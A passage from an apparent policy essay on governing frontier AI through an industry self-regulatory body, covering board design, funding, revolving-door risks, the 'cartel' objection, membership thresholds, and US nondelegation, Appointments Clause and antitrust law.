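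Hassabis seems to want eminent scientists on the board, and Thomas describes him as envisioning winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. They would be hard to fool about a test result, but there are very few of them, and a great researcher may not want to confront a company. Thomas would prefer governors who resemble activist investors, people who buy shares in a company to force its managers to change. In Thomas's design, the staff draft the rules and test the models, while the board approves the rules and decides disputes. Board members would therefore need to be good at questioning experts, but they could judge only what the staff showed them.

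Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors instead of getting a seat each, which should make it harder for one firm to push through rules that suit it. Each new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervising agency could veto the choice. Since there would be no sitting independents at the start, the statute would have to name the first independents or create a committee to choose them.

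Requiring both industry and independent governors to approve candidates for independent seats should keep out partisans, but it could also erode the independent majority. Suppose a board has seven independent governors and five industry governors, and nine developers elect the industry governors one seat at a time. Five developers that vote together win all five industry seats. Their governors can then reject every candidate for an independent seat. Once three independent governors' terms have ended without replacements, the industry has a majority of five to four.

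Congress could prevent this by keeping outgoing governors in place until their successors take office. It could also require a single election for all five industry seats, with one vote per developer. The four developers outside the bloc could then be sure of two seats.

Voting blocs are a realistic worry because some of the companies own stakes in others. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, and Google, a founder of SAFA, has a stake in Anthropic, another founder. A statute could treat companies linked by large stakes as a single voter.

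Board members who are independent of developers also don't necessarily represent the public. A retired banker with no AI investments would pass FINRA's test without representing anyone a model might harm. Gondwe's *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026) demands a "public-interest majority" on FARO's board, not just Google's mix of independent and industry members. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) similarly calls for government and civil society to take part in setting standards.

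### Do public members change decisions?

Some of the most relevant evidence comes from the state boards that license and discipline American doctors. In *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline* (2010), Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared these boards using data from 1993 to 2003. Larger boards, boards with more staff, and boards with more organisational independence from state government disciplined doctors more often, while public oversight made no detectable difference.

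More discipline is not always better. The study also provides little evidence about boards with a public majority, because such boards are rare. Rebecca Allensworth found in *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017) that the law requires about 85 per cent of state licensing boards to have a majority from the profession they regulate.

Research on company boards suggests why public members may achieve little. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas studied American companies that had to add outside directors because of new regulations. Performance improved at companies that outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at those where information was hard to obtain. A frontier developer surely belongs in the second group. The study measured benefits to shareholders, not to the public, so it is only indirect evidence. But like the medical study,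 it suggests that public governors probably need their own technical staff and direct access to the examiners' findings more than a few extra seats.

### Who pays

In the Washington Examiner, Hoefer suggests that members' fees should pay for the body, as they do at FINRA. Thomas prefers a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers.

As a hypothetical example, if the body costs $200 million a year and the largest developer pays 40 per cent of that in fees, that developer can threaten to withhold $80 million. If customers spend $400 billion a year on computing, a 0.05 per cent levy on that spending would instead raise the $200 million from thousands of customers.

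Accounting offers a precedent for both arrangements. In 2000, the profession refused to pay for reviews that its oversight board wanted to conduct. Congress replaced that system in 2002 and charged most of the new regulator's costs to the companies that the firms audited, so an audit firm could no longer cut off the regulator's funding.

A levy would work less well in AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the largest providers of computing, and each builds frontier models or has invested heavily in a company that does. The levy would also have to cover the computing these companies use themselves. Otherwise Anthropic would pay the levy on the chips it rents, while Google would pay nothing on the chips in its own data centres.

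Whoever approves the budget also gains influence. In Thomas's plan, the body would propose its own budget and the supervising agency would approve it, but the statute would keep the budget between a minimum and a maximum share of computing spending, so neither could underfund the body or let it grow without limit. Gondwe wants funding to be required by law and administered by someone independent.

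SAFA could not impose a levy. If its three founders paid equal shares, each could remove a third of its income by leaving. The founders could reduce that risk by paying several years in advance. But SAFA would still depend on them for access to their models, and probably for engineers on loan, so secure funding would not make it fully independent.

### Who gets hired

Google's Kent Walker argues that industry money would let the body hire computer scientists at market salaries (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*). Developers would want to hire the same people, so examiners might be lenient with a future employer.

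Research on this "revolving door" is mixed. Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015) and found that, overall, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, probably because lawyers could show their skill by winning. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among patent examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and were also lenient towards other possible employers.

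An AI examiner's position would be closer to the patent examiner's than to the SEC lawyer's. The SEC's lawyers fought in public against opponents who might later want to hire them, whereas an AI examiner would do most of the work in confidence, so a developer could notice leniency that outsiders could not see. Publishing more of the examiners' findings would therefore help correct their incentives.

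Existing rules on conflicts of interest miss some obvious cases. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard for independent evaluations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could be negotiating for a job at a company while writing a report on it. He adds that the standard cannot stop evaluators from worrying about whether a company will invite them back.

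Other critics object to social and financial ties between METR and Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff" (Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026)). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties deserve disclosure, but they do not show that METR's findings are biased, and METR has publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's risk reports.

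The planned industry body could also have such overlaps. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser to SAFA, already advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. So few experts are available that a complete ban on overlaps could leave the body short of staff. The body could at least forbid people from holding posts there and at a developer at the same time.

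Gondwe would limit movement between the regulator and the companies. If examiners couldn't join a developer for two years after leaving, an engineer who might otherwise earn $1 million a year could lose a large part of $2 million, so many would never apply. The body could pay departing examiners for some of that time. This would be expensive, but probably less damaging than having a staff who are all looking for their next job.

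### The "cartel" objection

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, published the best-known attack on joint standards in September 2026, the day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them, an arrangement Gomez calls "a cartel by any other name".

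Gomez's best example is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. It later recognised several more, which Gomez leaves out, but they disappeared through mergers, and twenty-five years later there were again only three. Newcomers had no clear way in until Congress created an application process in 2006. Companies paid the three agencies to rate their bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

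As the example shows, the objection concerns safety as well as fairness, because an officially recognized group of companies and evaluators can keep out competitors who might have exposed its mistakes.

The objection can apply even to developers who are sincere about the danger, because a large developer may want a safety rule and still benefit if smaller competitors find it harder to afford. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal as "raising rivals' costs". Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators and asks governments to require the same of its competitors. The newspaper borrows an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them for profit.

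Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer cannot recall every copy or monitor how they use it. If the body required every developer to be able to suspend its model, it would in effect ban open release, however much an open developer was willing to spend. Companies that offer their models only through their own services would comply easily and face fewer competitors.

Meta and Nvidia also oppose new oversight, though neither is a small company struggling with fixed costs. Hoffman (2026) writes in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg "certainly wants no part" of an AI version of OPEC, the oil producers' cartel. Nvidia's Jensen Huang says predictions that AI could destroy humanity are "not grounded on science", and thanked Trump for "seeing through" the warnings (Taha, in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*). Nvidia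 sells most of the chips that AI runs on and would probably sell fewer if the industry slowed down.

Gomez has a commercial interest too. Cohere sells models that customers run on their own computers. Observer's *Inside Cohere's $20 Billion Sovereignty Bet, With Co-Founder Nick Frosst* (2026) reports that Cohere received a "huge number of inbounds" from worried companies and governments when the government's order took Anthropic's models offline in June. Gomez wants the public and government to find the solutions, in consultation with industry, but he also praised Trump's opposition to self-regulation, according to *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026). Trump was also resisting government regulation, so that position left the United States with neither kind of regulation in the short run.

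Hoffman doubts that an AI cartel will form, because he thinks technology executives are too competitive to keep an agreement to restrict output. If he is right, they may not keep an agreement to test their models either.

### Who gains if the threshold moves?

The usual reply to Gomez is that only a few companies build models dangerous enough to need such a body. Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner, would exempt ordinary users of AI systems, start-ups that build on someone else's model, and researchers who experiment with open ones. Under that exemption, most small companies would bear no direct burden as long as nobody changed the threshold to cover them.

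Large developers could gain from lowering the membership threshold, because compliance would take a larger share of their smaller competitors' revenue. If compliance costs $50 million a year regardless of size, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.25 per cent of it, and one with $500 million spends 10 per cent. Raising the threshold would exempt the smaller developer, but its models would go unexamined and it would have no vote. Thomas wants start-ups that train frontier models to be members so that they can vote. But if small developers could vote without bearing the costs, they could vote for expensive rules that applied only to their larger competitors.

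A fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would cover more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing falls by 30 per cent each year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $34 million in three years.

Walker wants to base the threshold on capability instead of computing power, because smaller models are becoming more capable. Such a threshold could be fixed or relative. Townhall claims that Meta's open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, a fixed threshold would cover them about four months after the leaders, and the promised exemption would be brief. A relative threshold, such as one covering only the five best models, would keep exempting trailing models even after they had become as dangerous as the models that first caused alarm.

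A fixed capability threshold makes more sense for safety, since a model does not become harmless when a better one appears. But it partly supports Gomez's complaint, because smaller developers will eventually fall under rules that the leaders wrote before they joined. Congress could partly address this by requiring the body to review its early rules whenever a new group of members joins, and by paying for small developers' tests.

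Thomas would have the supervising agency set the threshold, rather than the members. Under his proposal, companies that offer open models to customers would stay outside the industry body and follow the agency's rules. They would have no vote in the body, but their competitors with closed models would not write their rules. The agency could keep a register of approved open models and test them at public expense. SAFA has no such separation, because it would set its own threshold.

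### Control by the White House

An agency that sets the threshold could move it to help a president's friends or hurt his critics. Thomas argues that a private board offers better protection against this than an agency, now that the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. In his plan, only the board could remove its members, and they would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a president could not replace the whole board in one term.

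Private legal status does not by itself protect a board from political control. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, is private, but the SEC appoints its members. In June 2021, less than five months after President Biden took office, the SEC removed the board's chairman, William Duhnke. His successor, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, six months after Trump returned to office. A board's protection depends on the rules for appointing and removing its members, and Thomas's rules are much stronger than the accounting board's. The medical boards offer modest support for his argument, since the more independent ones disciplined doctors more often.

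Even so, a hostile president could use the supervising agency to reject new governors, refuse to approve rules, or hold the budget at its legal minimum. According to Taha, Trump has dismissed calls to restrain AI as "hoaxes". An agency that shared this view could leave a well-designed board with nothing to enforce.

The government can also bypass the body. The June order against Anthropic took effect within hours, Observer reports, and lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department used export controls, so an independent industry board could have criticised the order but not cancelled it.

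Protecting the board from the president also makes it harder for voters to correct. If only the board could remove its own members, an honest administration would have trouble fixing a board that the industry had captured. As a compromise, securities law lets the SEC remove a governor of a self-regulatory body, but only after a hearing and on limited grounds, such as wilfully breaking the law or abusing the position. An AI statute could copy that power and let the governor appeal to a court.

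## Would such a body be lawful in the United States?

A voluntary body such as SAFA would have no government power, but its members would be competitors making agreements with one another, which antitrust law restricts. Having an agency supervise the body would ease that problem but raise a constitutional one, because the body would then use powers that belong to the government, and courts would ask whether public officials controlled it closely enough.

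### Lessons from coal

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the federal government may not give its powers to private parties without supervising them. The doctrine comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases about coal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026).

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers negotiate minimum wages and maximum hours with mine workers and then bound smaller producers to those terms without their agreement. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to people whose interests might conflict with those of others in the same business. A law that let the three largest AI developers write testing rules for all the others would have the same fault.

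Congress then gave a federal commission the final say. Boards of coal producers could propose minimum prices, which the commission could approve, reject or change. The producers still profited from high prices, but no minimum price was binding until the commission approved it. The Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

Those officials may not need to conduct a close review. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission calculate what telephone companies owe to a fund for affordable service. The challengers complained that the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court said it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

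This helps an AI body that needs to update its tests quickly, because its agency could approve a sensible change within days. But the Court also stressed that the private company made no policy and only did arithmetic. An AI body would make policy whenever it decided how much risk was acceptable, so its agency would need the power to reject those decisions.

### The horseracing cases

The most important test of these principles is under way in horseracing. In 2020 Congress gave a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. Racing associations and several states sued.

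Opponents of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority won in 2022 in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, because the FTC could check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the law but could not reject them as bad policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC told them that it had no power to question the Authority's view. Congress responded by letting the FTC cancel, add to or change the rules, as the SEC can with FINRA's. The Fifth Circuit now accepts the Authority's rulemaking, and so does the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states.

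The two courts disagree about enforcement. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit held that the Authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court put that decision on hold that October (Jenner & Block, *Racing on the Emergency Docket*). On 30 June 2025 the justices set the decision aside and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider it in light of *Consumers' Research* (SCOTUSblog, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority*).

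The Sixth Circuit upheld the law again that December. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote for a unanimous court that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit reached the same result as before, for reasons Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026).

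The Authority and its contractors can investigate people, demand their records, search their property, charge them and fine them without asking the FTC. In one case Duncan describes, private investigators went to a woman's home and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she later settled. An administrative law judge and the FTC can review a penalty afterwards, but the penalty takes effect immediately unless one of them suspends it. The FTC has no role when the Authority asks a court for an injunction.

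Duncan compares this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets. Even if the police later reviewed the fines, the enthusiasts would still be enforcing the law. He adds that if someone settles, a public official may never look at the case.

The Sixth Circuit thought later review was enough because the reviewers consider a penalty afresh. It added that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to require the Authority to ask permission before bringing cases. The Fifth Circuit replied that Congress had given those decisions to the Authority, and that the FTC could not rewrite the law. Part of the disagreement is about timing. The challengers attacked the whole law in advance, so the Sixth Circuit had to find only that some uses of it were valid. A person facing a particular search or fine could still bring a narrower challenge in that circuit.

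The Fifth Circuit's point about settlements is more worrying for AI. Thomas expects an AI body to settle nearly all disputes, so without a further safeguard, most of its enforcement might never reach a public official. Congress also could not avoid the problem simply by making developers consent to inspections when they join. People in horseracing had to agree to follow the Authority's rules and cooperate with its investigations, and the Fifth Circuit still treated enforcement as a government power.

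Oklahoma asked the Supreme Court in May to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026), and the federal government has asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's. Both petitions were still pending in September. The Eighth Circuit had also upheld enforcement, but the Supreme Court set that decision aside, and the Eighth Circuit had not ruled again by June. Until the Supreme Court settles the matter, anyone drafting an AI law would be wise to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because a developer with operations in Texas could probably sue there.

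### How safe is the FINRA model?

The Fifth Circuit contrasted the horseracing Authority with FINRA. The SEC can investigate brokers and sue them itself, take over enforcement from FINRA, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition. The FTC has none of these powers over the Authority. But Duncan expressly declined to say whether FINRA was constitutional.

Thomas would give his AI agency most of the SEC's powers, and says leaving enforcement to the body alone would raise nondelegation problems. But his rule that only the board may remove its members would take away one of the controls the Fifth Circuit counted in FINRA's favour. Giving the agency the SEC's limited power to remove them would make the law easier to defend.

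NERC, which sets standards for the electricity grid, would be a riskier model than FINRA in one respect. Its supervisor, FERC, can reject its standards or order new ones, but can't edit them. Thomas notes that some courts have suggested a supervisor must be able to edit a private body's rules. If Congress modelled FARO on NERC, it might have to give FARO's supervisor that power.

A court has limited FINRA's own use of its most severe penalty, expulsion. FINRA accused a brokerage called Alpine Securities of breaking an order to stop mistreating customers, and tried to expel it through a fast-track process that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed the merits. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that this was probably unlawful because expulsion can put a firm out of business, as the Cato Institute explains. The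 ruling was preliminary, and FINRA could continue its case against Alpine as long as any expulsion took effect only after SEC review.

Ordering a developer to withdraw its main model might do as much damage as expelling a brokerage. The body should therefore not have final authority over such an order, even for a few weeks. In an emergency, the body could recommend a suspension and the agency could impose it the same day.

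### Would the board members be federal officers?

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, argues that no amount of supervision would make such a body lawful. His objection rests on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The president must appoint senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, while Congress can let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint junior ones. FINRA's directors and examiners help to enforce federal law, but none were appointed in either way. Morgan concludes that FINRA is unconstitutional and that a copy for AI would be too. His foundation has made the same argument about FINRA in a court case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

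Thomas had published his design a week earlier. In it, he addresses the nondelegation problem by having the agency approve rules and share enforcement, but he does not discuss the Appointments Clause.

The Fifth Circuit's horseracing decision contains the best available answer. The court applied a test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). In that case, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government for the purposes of free speech because Congress had created it by special law to serve public goals and the government had permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing Authority was a Delaware corporation that existed before the horseracing law and chose its own directors. The Fifth Circuit therefore considered it private and not subject to the Appointments Clause.

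The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the Fifth Circuit should have asked whether people hold significant federal power, since otherwise the government could avoid constitutional limits by hiring a corporation. The court thought the nondelegation doctrine already prevented that, because a private body must work under an agency. Cato has asked the Supreme Court to consider the question. If the justices agree with Cato, Congress would have to change how the body's leaders are appointed, and FINRA could face a similar problem.

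Under current law, Congress would be safer recognising an existing organisation, such as the Frontier Model Forum, than creating one. The agency could veto candidates for the organisation's board but should not choose most of them, because that could make the organisation legally part of the government. The SEC appoints the members of the accounting board, and in a 2010 Supreme Court case about its structure, both sides agreed that it was part of the government despite its private legal form.

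### What *Slaughter* adds

Whether the courts consider the board public or private has mattered more since *Trump v. Slaughter*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, 6–3, that Congress could not stop the president from removing members of the FTC at will. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must control everyone who exercises that power.

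An AI body would do at least two of those things. If a court decided that the body was part of the government, the president could probably dismiss its board members, however long their terms were. On the same day, the justices let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from dismissal because of the Fed's distinct history, but a new AI regulator would be unlikely to have a comparable history. Thomas's plan to shield the board from politics therefore works only if the board remains private.

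Even then, *Slaughter* limits the body's protection from political pressure. To satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, Congress has to let an agency approve the body's most important decisions. The president can now remove the head of almost any agency, and so could have this one refuse to approve a penalty against a friendly developer.

Congress could make such favouritism harder by putting several commissioners in charge of the agency and requiring more than a bare majority for some decisions. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules of this kind, but that they can slow an agency down or stop it from acting. For an AI agency, it would make sense to require a larger majority to overrule the body's safety findings, but only a bare majority to suspend a dangerous model.

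### What the body could do alone

A private organisation does not need approval to research risks, publish voluntary tests or rate developers that agree to an assessment, and it could do all three faster than an agency. The Cato Institute suggests that a "hybrid body", rather than a purely private one, might issue provisional certificates and recommend repairs under public criteria.

The agency must approve any rule that binds unwilling developers before the rule takes effect. After *Alpine*, it must also approve an expulsion before it takes effect, and the same should probably apply to suspending a model. Only the agency should sue in federal court to enforce the law.

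Investigations and ordinary fines fall between these groups. In the Sixth Circuit, the body could probably act first and let the agency review a fine later. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, Congress should let the agency approve, stop or take over any investigation, suspend fines until the agency has had a chance to review them, and send settlements to the agency too. With five or six members, the body would have few enough cases for an agency official to read every one.

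Developers should not help decide cases against their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that the horseracing Authority was biased, partly because the law bars people with a financial interest in racehorses from its board. Thomas's board would include governors elected by developers. Those governors could help propose rules, as the coal producers did in 1940, but an accused developer would have a strong complaint if its rivals also decided its punishment.

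### When competitors agree to be careful

SAFA avoids most of these constitutional questions because it would rely on its members' consent. Antitrust law is a bigger obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers or competitors who win a damages case under it can collect three times their losses. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

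Suppose three developers agree not to release a model until it has passed a test for biological risk. Each still decides what to build, how to pass the test and what to charge, and the test gives customers useful information about the product. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the developers would have a good chance of winning.

If the developers agreed not to release anything more capable for six months, they would keep better products from customers whether or not a particular model was dangerous. That looks much more like a cartel limiting its output. The developers would argue that competition was pushing them to take risks, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court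 held that a defendant could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful, and that only Congress could make that exception.

This is a serious problem for any agreement to slow down, because the usual argument for such an agreement is that competition makes developers careless. A developer may slow down on its own, but it takes a legal risk if it first asks its rivals to do the same.

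Encouragement from the White House would not remove that risk. In the 1930s, major oil companies bought up surplus petrol to support prices, and later argued that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave the companies no immunity. Neither the White House's request that the three companies agree on standards nor the September accord amounts to an exemption.

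### Standards that shut out a rival

Competitors can also break the law by using a safety standard to exclude somebody. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker. It gave him no hearing and would not tell him why. The Court held that the Exchange's duty to regulate its members did not excuse this treatment. Under later cases, an unfair procedure is not illegal in itself, and expulsion matters most when a firm cannot compete without membership. If cloud companies refused to carry the models of any developer outside SAFA, an excluded developer would have a much stronger case.

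*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned an electrical safety code that many state and local governments adopted as law. A company wanted the code to approve plastic pipes for electrical wires. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. The Court held Allied Tube, one of the producers, liable even though it had followed the association's rules, because private standard-setting is acceptable only if it keeps self-interested competitors from controlling the result. The boiler-code case had already shown that an association can be liable too.

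State backing does not automatically protect a self-regulatory body from antitrust law. In North Carolina, practising dentists held six of the eight seats on the state's dental board, which told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the board had no antitrust immunity because no disinterested state official actively supervised it. Active supervision required an official to review the substance of such decisions and have the power to veto or change them.

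That rule applies to state bodies. For a federal body, courts ask whether Congress exempted it from antitrust law, expressly or by implication. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court let the Exchange fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over them and the SEC had used it. If an agency approved a body's rules without properly studying them, the arrangement might therefore satisfy the Constitution after *Consumers' Research* but leave developers less certain of protection from antitrust lawsuits. Proper review by the agency would help with both the constitutional and antitrust questions.

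### Four ways to reduce the risk

The easiest precaution is to request a business review letter. The developers would describe their plan, and the Justice Department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. But the letter would not bind states, competitors or customers, and the Department could change its mind.

Sharing warnings already carries fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said jointly that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Their statement covers much of what an AI body would say about a shared fault in test environments, but not an agreement on when to release models.

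The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 offers partial protection. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to an organisation that writes voluntary standards. If the organisation has notified the government, the Act also limits damages to the actual loss, so an organisation found liable for a $200 million loss would owe $200 million instead of $600 million. An organisation must have open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and appeals to qualify. Three companies meeting in private would probably not qualify. The Act protects the organisation and not the companies that take part in it, so OpenAI could still owe triple damages.

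A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which Thomas suggests as a first step, would give the companies a defence in court. The president would have to find that there may be a direct threat to national defence, and the Attorney General would have to find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not reasonably achieve its purpose. The government would sponsor the agreement and monitor the meetings. The defence would cover only actions within the agreement, which would expire after five years unless the government renewed it. This is probably the strongest protection available without a new law, but it depends on the president's willingness to use it.

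Congress could also write a new exemption, as Thomas proposes. It should cover joint testing, warnings about faults and release conditions that the agency has approved, but not prices, wages or the division of customers. An exemption would also prevent companies that regard the body as a cartel from bringing antitrust claims over the exempt activities. In return, any company harmed by a rule, whether or not it is a member, should be able to challenge the rule before the agency and then in court.

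### The legal basis of each power

The table assumes that SAFA has signed contracts with its members, and that the statute for a supervised body is drafted cautiously enough to satisfy the Fifth Circuit.

| Power | Voluntary body | Supervised body |
|---|---|---|
| Write rules | Members' contract, with some antitrust protection under the 2004 Act if it qualifies | Statute, once the agency approves each rule |
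| Interpret rules | Members' contract | Statute, if the agency can overrule the interpretation |
| Test models and inspect records | Members' consent | Statute, if the agency can stop or take over an investigation |
| Share warnings about faults | Ordinary antitrust law, which allows most technical warnings | Statute, with an express exemption |
| Fine a member | Members' contract, if a court considers the amount reasonable | Statute, with the fine on hold until the agency can review it |
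| Suspend a model | Members' contract, with a high antitrust risk | An agency order, on the body's recommendation |
| Expel a member | Members' contract, with a higher antitrust risk if firms need membership to compete | Statute, after the agency has reviewed the case |
| Sue a developer | Contract law only | The agency sues |
| Agree on a slower pace | A Defense Production Act agreement, if the president sponsors one | A new exemption, with the agency's approval |
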